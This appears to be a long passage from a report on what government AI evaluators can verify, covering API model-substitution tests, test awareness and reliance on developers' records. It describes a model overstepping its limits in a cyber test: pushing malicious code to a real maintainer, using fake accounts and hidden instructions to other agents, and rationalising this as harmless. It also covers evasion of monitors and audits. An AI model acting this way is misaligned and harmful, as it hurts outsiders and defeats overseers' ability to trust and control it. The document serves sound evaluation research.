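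Evaluators can also compare things other than text. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an agent's choice of tools, which may be more relevant to a hacking test than its prose style.

### What identity tests have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of them one model at one hosting company. The models were four versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, so the researchers could generate trusted replies themselves for comparison. They found that 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's weights. One service's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as a completely different model would.

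The test can detect a difference but can't identify its cause, which could be compression, a wrong setting or another model. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

A pass is weaker evidence. In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median sensitivity of 77.4 per cent to changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. But it detected one common form of compression in Llama 3.1 8B only 8 per cent of the time, barely above its 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

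#### Unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They then audited 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three services, with a program that sends chosen questions and matches the replies to a library of known models. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model. Some mismatches were mild, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but at two services the supposed GPT-5 resembled a small open model from China.

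A service could match the right model and still perform abnormally. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services matched correctly, but they answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own service. Their answers under one type of jailbreak were also less harmful, scoring about 0.67 for harmfulness compared with 0.90 for Google's service. An evaluator who used one of these services would have underestimated the model's ability and overestimated the strength of its safeguards.

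Zhang and colleagues then set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the claimed model and three serving a substitute. The matching program missed 5 per cent of the substitutions and the MMD test missed 18.67 per cent. Their false-alarm rates were 3 and 4.67 per cent, respectively.

#### Partial and deliberate substitution

Detecting a substituted model is much harder if the service uses it for only some replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from a full model and a compressed version. When 20 per cent came from the compressed version, the MMD test did no better than chance. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise audit questions and use the real model only for those. This is a serious weakness for government evaluators, because the developer usually knows which account belongs to the government and doesn't need to recognise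 the questions.

Evaluators can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. When Cai and colleagues gave three models the instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI", such questions identified them much less accurately. Even without the instruction, models gave their family name at best and could rarely state their size or whether their weights were compressed.

Honest services also differ in their default instructions and in *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Tolerating these differences can make a test too lenient to catch real substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two older tests, including the MMD test, to tolerate them. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test detected a service that replaced 10 per cent of its replies.

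*API-TAIL* proposes a test that scores how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise of the word piece at position *t*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives it. *H*ₜ is the model's expected surprise at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. The tester first finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch center on zero, which removes most of the differences between honest services. She then counts the replies that still score above 3. This count can reveal a few substituted replies even when the batch as a whole looks normal.

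The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 honest endpoints. Sensitivity depended heavily on the substitute. These figures are for an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests at the services' default settings:

| Substitute | Detected when it wrote 10% of replies | Detected when it wrote 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 100% | 100% |
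| A smaller model in the same series (Qwen3.8-Flash) | 99% | 100% |
| The previous version, run by an outside host | 69% | 98% |
| The previous version, run by its own developer | 0% | 7% |

The almost complete failure in the bottom row is worrying for government evaluators, because the easiest substitute for a developer to use is probably an older version of its own model. This substitution could even happen by mistake, if some servers missed an update.

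A test can also raise an alarm when the model hasn't changed. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78 per cent of complete model substitutions and only 8 per cent of small temperature changes, but it flagged 61 per cent of cases in which the same model switched between low and high reasoning effort. An evaluator would want to know about such a switch, since a model that reasons less may solve fewer tasks, but she couldn't conclude from the alarm alone that the developer had swapped models.

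### The missing reference

All these comparisons need replies that the tester already trusts. Gao and colleagues generated theirs from Meta's published weights. *API-TAIL* requires the weights of the claimed model. Zhang and colleagues relied on the developers' official services. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) states that its method works only for open models, because the tester has to run an authentic copy.

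Evaluators who can reach a closed model only through its developer's service have no trusted copy of the model to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues could treat the official service as genuine, but these evaluators need to check that service. If they ask the developer for reference replies, they can learn whether two of the developer's systems agree, but not whether either is the model the developer says it is. More questions and better statistics don't solve this, because the reference replies still come from the developer.

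#### "Unchanged between our two test dates"

Evaluators can still compare a service's replies with its own earlier ones. They can then report that they found no change between two dates, even without knowing which model they tested on either date.

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues demonstrated a cheap way to detect changes to a model when the service reveals word probabilities. They sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next word pieces. Because these vary slightly between requests, they compared averages using a permutation test. In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training. They estimated that hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

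Researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found at least 36 likely changes. Nine of these were at the hosting company Fireworks, whose endpoints were monitored for a combined 4.1 years, which is about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a one-in-six chance of changing during a 30-day government test. Developers of closed models may change their endpoints more or less often, and some of the detected changes may have been new hardware or software with little effect on the model's capabilities.

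Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, revealed these probabilities. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues therefore uses text alone. It looks for inputs on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two next word pieces:

1. The tester sends many random inputs, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Most produce the same word piece every time.
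2. She keeps the inputs that produce more than one, and repeats them to record how often each word piece appears.
3. Later she sends the same inputs again. Even a slight change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of the word pieces stops appearing.

This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. Most of the services the researchers tried had enough of these undecided inputs, and finding them usually took fewer than 1,500 requests.

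Neither method covers what happened between checks. A developer could also recognise an unusual input that arrives every hour, and a change in the system prompt might affect hacking tasks without affecting the reply to "x". A careful claim would therefore be "we found no change between 3 March and 2 April in the replies to these inputs", along with the smallest change the test could have detected.

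#### Comparing two accounts

Evaluators could also open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer, and compare the replies with those from their official account. If the replies match, and the developer can't identify the customer account, evaluators have some evidence that customers get the same system as the government.

The comparison works only if both accounts are supposed to have the same settings. If the developer has given the government a helpful-only version, the replies will differ for a legitimate reason. Restricting the comparison to harmless questions may not remove that difference. Gao and colleagues found that further training on computer code also changed how a model continued passages from Wikipedia, so training that removes refusals could also change replies to harmless questions. The evaluators would then have to rely on the developer's claim that the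 two versions have the same underlying abilities.

### The case of Ox Alpha

In August 2026, developers could use an anonymous model called Ox Alpha for free on OpenRouter. Evaluators could have shown that the service called Ox Alpha solved a particular task, but they couldn't have named the company responsible or compared the model properly with its predecessors.

ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026) reports that outsiders had linked Ox Alpha to Z.ai's GLM family, based on technical similarities and the server's behaviour. Z.ai then confirmed on 26 August that Ox Alpha was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash. The outside clues were enough to identify the family, but resemblance to a family is much weaker evidence about the exact version, and two versions can differ greatly in their dangerous abilities.

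Z.ai also released the weights, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported. Anyone who had saved replies from Ox Alpha could now compare them with replies from a downloaded copy. The British and American institutes could do the same with their saved replies from Kimi K3.

Comparing Ox Alpha's replies with those of a downloaded copy needs care, because a preview can differ from the final release and because different chips and software can slightly change a model's output even when the weights are identical. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with random word choice switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Z.ai ran Ox Alpha entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*.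 A small difference in replies would therefore not prove that the weights had changed.

### Hashes and attestation

Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty if the developer provides cryptographic evidence. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight in a model's file gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to work out a large model's weights from its hash. A developer could therefore give the government a hash of its model without revealing the weights.

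If two hashes match, the files are identical. Suppose a developer provides a hash of a model's weights on the day of a test and publishes the weights a year later. Anyone can then hash the published file and check that it is the file the developer hashed. But the hash doesn't prove that the developer's server was running that file during the test, because the developer could have hashed one model and served another.

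A hash also identifies only what is in the file. If it covers only the weights, the developer can change the system prompt or filters without changing the hash. Changing the file format also changes the hash, even if the model behaves the same.

*Hardware attestation* connects the hash to the machine that answers. It uses a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which the server's operator can't secretly alter. A typical check has three steps:

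1. The evaluator sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, and signs the hash and the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The evaluator verifies the signature using the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hash with the expected one.

If everything matches, a genuine chip loaded those exact files. Evaluators no longer have to trust the developer on this point, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or broken into the protected area. They also need to know what the attested software does, because a program with a valid hash could still forward questions to another server. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a reliable way to distribute or verify model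 hashes.

The slowdown seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without protection. Protection reduced the chip's text output by about 15 per cent when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so its slowdown could differ. The researchers saw getting providers to adopt the technology as the main obstacle.

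Attestation is especially useful to evaluators who don't have the weights because they can compare hashes without seeing the files themselves. If the signed hash is the same on two dates, the files are the same, and the evaluators don't need a statistical test. If the public service provides the same signed hash to its customers, the evaluators know that those customers are using the files the evaluators tested. The same protected hardware could let evaluators run deeper tests on weights they can't copy, but they don't need those tests to confirm that the files are the same.

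To cover all customers, the developer would have to provide attestation on every server that answers them, because attestation on one server doesn't show which model another is running. The developer's staff may also use a newer model on servers that outsiders never reach, and signatures from the public service can't show whether that model exists.

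## Claims about how a model behaves when nobody is testing it

Even if customers get exactly the model that evaluators tested, it may behave differently in ordinary use. Evaluators can infer ordinary behaviour from a test only if the test doesn't change the behaviour it measures. A police officer who stands in plain view with a speed gun can accurately measure how fast people drive past her, but she can't infer from those readings how fast they drive when she isn't there.

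Whether a model recognises a test matters less for claims about ability, because a model that breaks into a test computer is able to do so either way. It matters a great deal for claims about alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that evaluators assessing alignment have to find out what a model will do, which is harder than finding out what it can do.

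*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models often refused the work. A refusal doesn't show how a model would have done the work. A run without sabotage is reassuring only if the model would have behaved the same way for a real employer.

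### Advance notice in drug inspections

FDA investigators usually arrive at American drug plants unannounced, but foreign plants have generally had weeks of notice. In March 2022, the agency began a pilot in India and China to test what difference notice makes. According to GAO, plants in the "preannounced" group get at least eight weeks' notice, while those in the "unannounced" group get at most 72 hours and sometimes less than one hour. The FDA plans about 250 inspections in each group.

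By May 2024, the FDA had begun 110 unannounced inspections but only 32 preannounced ones. Travel restrictions, visa rules and new Chinese laws on espionage had slowed the work in China, which accounted for 28 of the 142 inspections. The FDA finished an internal evaluation of the first phase in India in April 2023, but the findings GAO relays are about logistics. At one plant, for example, staff told the investigators that they weren't ready for an inspection. Officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years. The FDA nevertheless announced in May 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad.

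Even the complete pilot could miss a moderate effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 13 per cent of preannounced inspections end in the FDA's worst class. With 250 inspections in each group, the share among unannounced inspections would have to be about 23 per cent for the FDA to have a roughly 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The FDA also sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection for safety, while most foreign inspections used to have one. If preannounced inspections in the pilot still have only one, the unannounced teams may find more faults because they have more people.

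A Danish trial is a possible counterexample to the idea that advance notice helps organisations hide faults. Researchers randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to announced or unannounced accreditation surveys, and found no significant difference in how well the two groups met the standards. Notice may matter little if staff can't fix the faults in time, or if they see no need to hide them. Hospital accreditation also differs from a drug inspection after which a plant could lose its American sales. The trial is still a good reason not to assume that every organisation performs better when it expects inspectors.

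### How evaluators measure a model's awareness of a test

A model gets no advance notice of a test, but the task itself can reveal that it is one. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Simulation awareness* is its recognition that the websites, people or computers it deals with aren't real. A model can have one without the other. In a hacking exercise, for example, it may correctly treat the target network as a simulation without suspecting that the evaluators are watching whether it stays within the rules.

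Evaluators can look for mentions of a test in the model's written reasoning, or ask the model afterwards what the task was for. Hosted access is enough for both if the developer provides the full reasoning. The two methods can give very different results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both for simulated hacking tasks given to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked about the purpose, the model identified such a test in 45 per cent of its answers. The lower figure may miss suspicions that the model didn't write down, and the question itself may have prompted some of the suspicions counted in the higher one.

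Written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the best the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Developers can also examine a model's internal state. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. For later models, Anthropic has an AI investigator examine the internal signals in each transcript, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the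 shares of transcripts that scored at least 6:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 29 per cent for Mythos Preview doesn't belong in this series, because it counts private suspicion even when the suspicion had no effect. As cheema points out, the newer figures don't show how, or how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might become more careful, or it might take a risk because it believes nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

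### The British institute's incident of July 2026

During a hacking test at UK AISI in late July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked someone who had nothing to do with the test, which provided rare evidence of how a model treats real people. The institute had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did in such tests at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

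Mythos 5 tried to get into the network through a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that the target might use. It submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm.

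On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). The institute then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as affected, or 21 per cent.

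These runs prove that Mythos 5 will attack outsiders under some conditions. They don't show how often it would do so in ordinary work, because the conditions were unusual:

- The institute had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.
- The institute had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such an instruction.
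- Neither model was commercially available in the configuration that the institute tested, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

Still, customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible and forget to forbid things that seem obviously wrong. The missing safeguards differ more from ordinary use than the faulty task does.

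The incident also shows that awareness of a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. According to the institute's August report, quoted by the software developer Willison, it is unclear how far the model recognised that they were real.

#### What the replays found

Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute investigated whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

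In some runs, the researchers let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI model simulated the responses of websites and tools, so nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt real people.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Only a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" made a large difference, and the model still kept attacking in 3 of 25 runs.

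Evidence that the maintainer was real did not reduce the attacks, as it should have if the model had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated. The belief therefore looks more like an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and found further signs of it. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, always for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its responses, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12 per cent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although the year was in fact 2026.

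The model may have recognised the replay as a simulation, in which case attacking would have hurt nobody. The original attack took place on the real internet, which weakens this objection. The replays don't show whether Mythos 5 would do the same outside hacking exercises, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that this would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions remained clear in just three models. Evaluators therefore can't rely on an interview to learn how a model will act. They can still discover such a gap through hosted access, since none of these experiments required the weights. The researchers did need the models' full reasoning, and needed the developers to switch off the cyber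 classifiers.

#### Why newer models did better

The institute also built 100 simulated hacking tasks to see how widespread the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
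| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their reasoning differed. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected an attack to fail, so it might attack if the job were easier. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that attacking would be wrong, which is more reassuring if that reasoning drove its behaviour. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text.

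Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment.

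Some arithmetic narrows the question. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test. Let *r* be its rate of attacks in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others. The rate that evaluators observe is:

observed rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Evaluators want to know *u*, the attack rate in runs the model takes for real, because it is the better guide to ordinary use. Suppose the attack rate fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 only because the newer model recognises tests. Mythos 5.1 would then still attack in 60 per cent of the runs it took for real, and never in the others. If *a* is the share of tests it recognises, (1 − *a*) × 0.6 must equal 0.003, so it would have to recognise 99.5 per cent of them. If it recognised only 90 per cent, *u* could be at most 3 per cent, which would still be a large improvement.

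Test awareness alone can therefore explain the result only if the model recognised almost every test. That is possible, since models can recognise tests without writing that they have. But it is a demanding condition, and some real improvement on this kind of task seems more likely than none. The improvement could be narrow, for instance if Anthropic had trained the model specifically against supply-chain attacks.

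Clean results are also weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. If all 300 of Opus 5.5's runs are independent and informative about its behaviour outside tests, the upper bound on its attack rate is 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If the model recognised 90 per cent of the runs as tests, only the other 30 are informative and the bound rises to about 10 per cent, while if it recognised all of them, the runs provide no bound.

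The result for GPT-6 Astra is even harder to interpret. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. The overall attack rate would be about 32 per cent if the model attacked in 36 per cent of those runs and none of the others, or in 24 per cent of those runs and all of the others. The institute could count the attacks in the 11 per cent of runs without such a statement, but the model may have suspected fabrication in those runs too without expressing it.

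### What evaluators can do about it

#### More realistic tasks

Evaluators with hosted access can do much themselves to make tests harder for the model to recognise, because they write the tasks and run the tools. They can add dull details, unfinished files and ordinary interruptions, then check whether the model mentions a test less often.

However, capable models can check details that are difficult to fake. In one run, Opus 5 considered verifying a website's security certificate mathematically to find out whether the simulator had invented the result. A simulator that makes up text can't produce a valid signature from a real certificate authority. More realism also helps only if evaluators can tell when a test is realistic enough, and a model that stops mentioning tests may still suspect that it is in one without writing that down.

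Real surroundings would solve the problem of fake details, but they can put real people at risk, as the July incident did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. Evaluators who want both safety and realism could copy real software and project histories onto an isolated network, though this takes more work than having an AI model improvise a website.

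#### Ordinary accounts

Evaluators could also test behaviour through undeclared customer accounts, which can help them detect a substituted model too. This is the closest equivalent to an unannounced inspection, because the developer doesn't know when to prepare.

Using an undeclared account does little to stop a model from recognising a test. The model usually receives the task and the developer's instructions but not the customer's name, so an artificial task is just as easy to recognise from any account. Ordinary accounts also have safeguards on, which rules out most tests of hacking. They suit milder questions, such as whether a coding agent falsely reports that it has finished a job. No government evaluator appears to have published a comparison of a model's behaviour through official and ordinary accounts, so the benefit of undeclared accounts remains open to debate.

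#### Samples of real use

Records of real use avoid the problem, as long as nobody set up the work as a test. They may also reveal behaviour that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic found Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only by monitoring the model's use inside the company, after a 24-hour review meant to catch alignment problems.

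Models also seem much less likely to suspect that they are in a simulation during real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76 per cent that OpenAI measured in its internal traffic, compared with 89 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in the institute's simulated tasks. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though the figures come from different methods and may concern different models.

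Evaluators would need very large samples to observe rare behaviours. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 completions, evaluators would need about 30,000 completions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They might also see the behaviour and not recognise it. In one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

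A search can also miss relevant records. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a set in which the model had internet access, and that set included one of the four cases. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious as those four. These transcripts came largely from tests, training and internal work, so they don't show how Claude behaves with customers.

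Outside evaluators with hosted access cannot see other people's conversations. However, a government that uses the model in its own offices could let evaluators sample its staff's conversations, with suitable privacy protections. The sample would show how the model behaves in ordinary use, though only with civil servants.

#### Suppressing the awareness

Evaluators with access to the model's internals can try to remove its awareness of being tested and repeat the test. To do this, they delete the part of its internal state that lies along a direction separating obvious tests from ordinary tasks. Le and colleagues used a similar method on sandbagging models, but they used a different direction and moved the internal state to a chosen position along it.

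Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic suppresses a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested and studies the effect. If the model misbehaves more after this change, awareness was probably making the original result look too good. For Mythos 5.2, though, cheema found little or no estimate in the system card of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

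An unchanged result is harder to interpret than a worse one, because the model's awareness of being tested may have had no effect, or the edit may have missed part of it. In experiments by Le and colleagues, small edits did almost nothing, while larger ones worked. Editing a model can also disturb it in other ways, so evaluators should make an equally large change in an unrelated direction for comparison. Evaluators could do all of this through structured access, but not through ordinary hosted access.

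### Which claims the evidence supports

Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour, even if the model believed that its surroundings were fake. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly judged that a real person was simulated, which answers much of the objection that attacking a simulated person is no worse than shooting one in a video game. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. How often it would happen in ordinary use is a separate question.

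A careful report of the incident might read: "In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations." Evaluators can be nearly certain of that from their logs. They can't conclude that Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in a fifth of its hacking jobs, because customers' jobs, instructions and safeguards differ from those in the exercise.

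Evaluators should report good behaviour more cautiously, for example: "Opus 5.5 did not try to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 300 simulated runs. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that the task might be an alignment test, and we do not know how often it suspected this without writing it down. We therefore give no upper limit on how often it would try to deliver such code in work it believes is real." With hosted access alone, evaluators can soften the last sentence by collecting evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, but they can't yet justify leaving it out.

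## Claims that rest on the developer's records or another government's report

Evaluators can learn about a model from tests and from documents, such as the developer's training logs, test results or risk report, or another government's findings. The conclusions they can draw from these documents depend on which facts they observed themselves, which they checked, and which they accepted without checking.

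### Observed, told and checked

In an invented example, a developer reports that its monitoring software raised an alarm for 95 of 100 attacks that its staff had planted as a test.

- An evaluator who only reads the report knows what the developer *told* her.
- If she gets the logs and counts 95 alarms, she has *checked* the number. But the logs also come from the developer, and they would look the same if staff had planted 130 attacks and left out 30 that the software missed.
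- If she plants attacks herself and watches for alarms, she has *observed* how the software handles them.

A conclusion that depends on several facts is no more certain than the least certain of them. Suppose an evaluator concludes that staff can safely use a model, and her conclusion depends on three facts. From her own tests, she is 95 per cent sure that the model can't build a certain attack. She is 99 per cent sure that the monitoring software works. She is 70 per cent sure that the staff use the version she tested, because she has only the developer's word for it. The chance that all three are true can't be more than 70 per cent, and if they are independent it is about 66 per cent. Another month of testing might make her certain about the attack, but that would raise the 66 per cent only to 69.

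This limit applies only to facts necessary to the argument. Several pieces of evidence for the same fact can be stronger together than the best of them alone, as long as they don't share a source of error.

### Records reviews in place of inspections

The FDA relied heavily on drug makers' records during the pandemic. In fiscal year 2021, it conducted only 365 inspections, 59 of them abroad. According to GAO, it also carried out nearly 600 records reviews that year, about half of them for foreign plants, to gather information that investigators would normally collect on site. Before the pandemic, it had used its power to demand records in this way for only ten plants, which it didn't routinely visit because of travel warnings.

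The reviews helped the FDA decide on drug applications and plan later inspections, but they had practical problems. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed found it hard to understand what the FDA wanted and why. Three of the groups said plants might send a large volume of records in the hope of including the records it wanted. Of the ten investigators GAO interviewed, three had difficulty with the volume of records and three had received the wrong documents.

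An investigator in a plant can ask about an odd entry immediately, whereas the FDA conducted its records reviews mostly by email. A phone call would have helped, but FDA officials believed that adding one would turn a compulsory records review into a voluntary remote evaluation, which the plant could decline.

The FDA issued final guidance on remote assessments in June 2025, after drafts in 2022 and 2024. The guidance keeps these assessments legally separate from inspections and leaves the agency free to visit a plant afterwards. Officials told GAO that they can't assess manufacturing practices as fully remotely as they can during a visit. They plan to use records reviews to decide which plants need a visit, to look into suspected violations and to support decisions on applications, but not to replace surveillance inspections routinely unless travel becomes difficult again.

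The TEMPER researchers were more optimistic about what central staff could catch in clinical trials, but many of the processes they proposed depend on sites filling in their logs honestly.

### When the records are false or missing

#### Intas

Intas Pharmaceuticals makes generic drugs in India, including cancer drugs for the American market. FDA investigators inspected its plant at Sanand, in Gujarat, in November and December 2022. According to the FDA's inspection report and its July 2023 warning letter, they found bags of torn and shredded quality records, some of them on a truck. They also found that a laboratory analyst had poured acid into a bin that held printed slips from the laboratory's scales.

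A review of the documents that Intas chose to send would probably have missed this. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 batches, four fail, and staff shred the records of those four tests. When the FDA asks for the results, it receives 16 genuine records, all showing passing results.

The reviewer's best chance of finding unreported tests would be to compare two records that the staff had not thought to make consistent. If a balance's memory shows 20 weighings and the laboratory reports 16 tests, she has a reason to ask about the other four. But she would have to request the balance's memory as well as the test results, and the staff would have to leave that memory intact.

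#### Ranbaxy

Another Indian company, Ranbaxy, falsified records of stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts. A manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. When investigators visited Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in 2006, they found samples in refrigerators, and the FDA questioned this in a warning letter that June. In 2009 the agency announced that the plant had falsified data in drug applications.

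Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2013, and the company paid $500 million in all. The case established that Ranbaxy had run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. The company had given the FDA false test dates, and its reports had not mentioned that it kept samples in refrigerators. Cold storage can make a drug seem to last longer than it would on a pharmacy shelf.

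A records review could have caught part of this. Ranbaxy's reports to the FDA would have looked normal, but laboratory instruments usually record when they run. A reviewer who asked for that raw data might have noticed that a "three-month" and a "six-month" test were run on the same afternoon. But she could hardly have learned about the refrigerators unless someone inspected the site.

The investigators also had a tip from a former Ranbaxy executive, Dinesh Thakur, who had alerted the FDA in 2005. Neither case shows how often visits expose fraud, because fraud that investigators miss during a visit doesn't lead to a warning letter.

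#### The same problem at an AI developer

An AI developer's records can mislead an evaluator even when the developer is honest. For example, Anthropic's first search for incidents was incomplete, so an evaluator who saw only its results would have counted too few.

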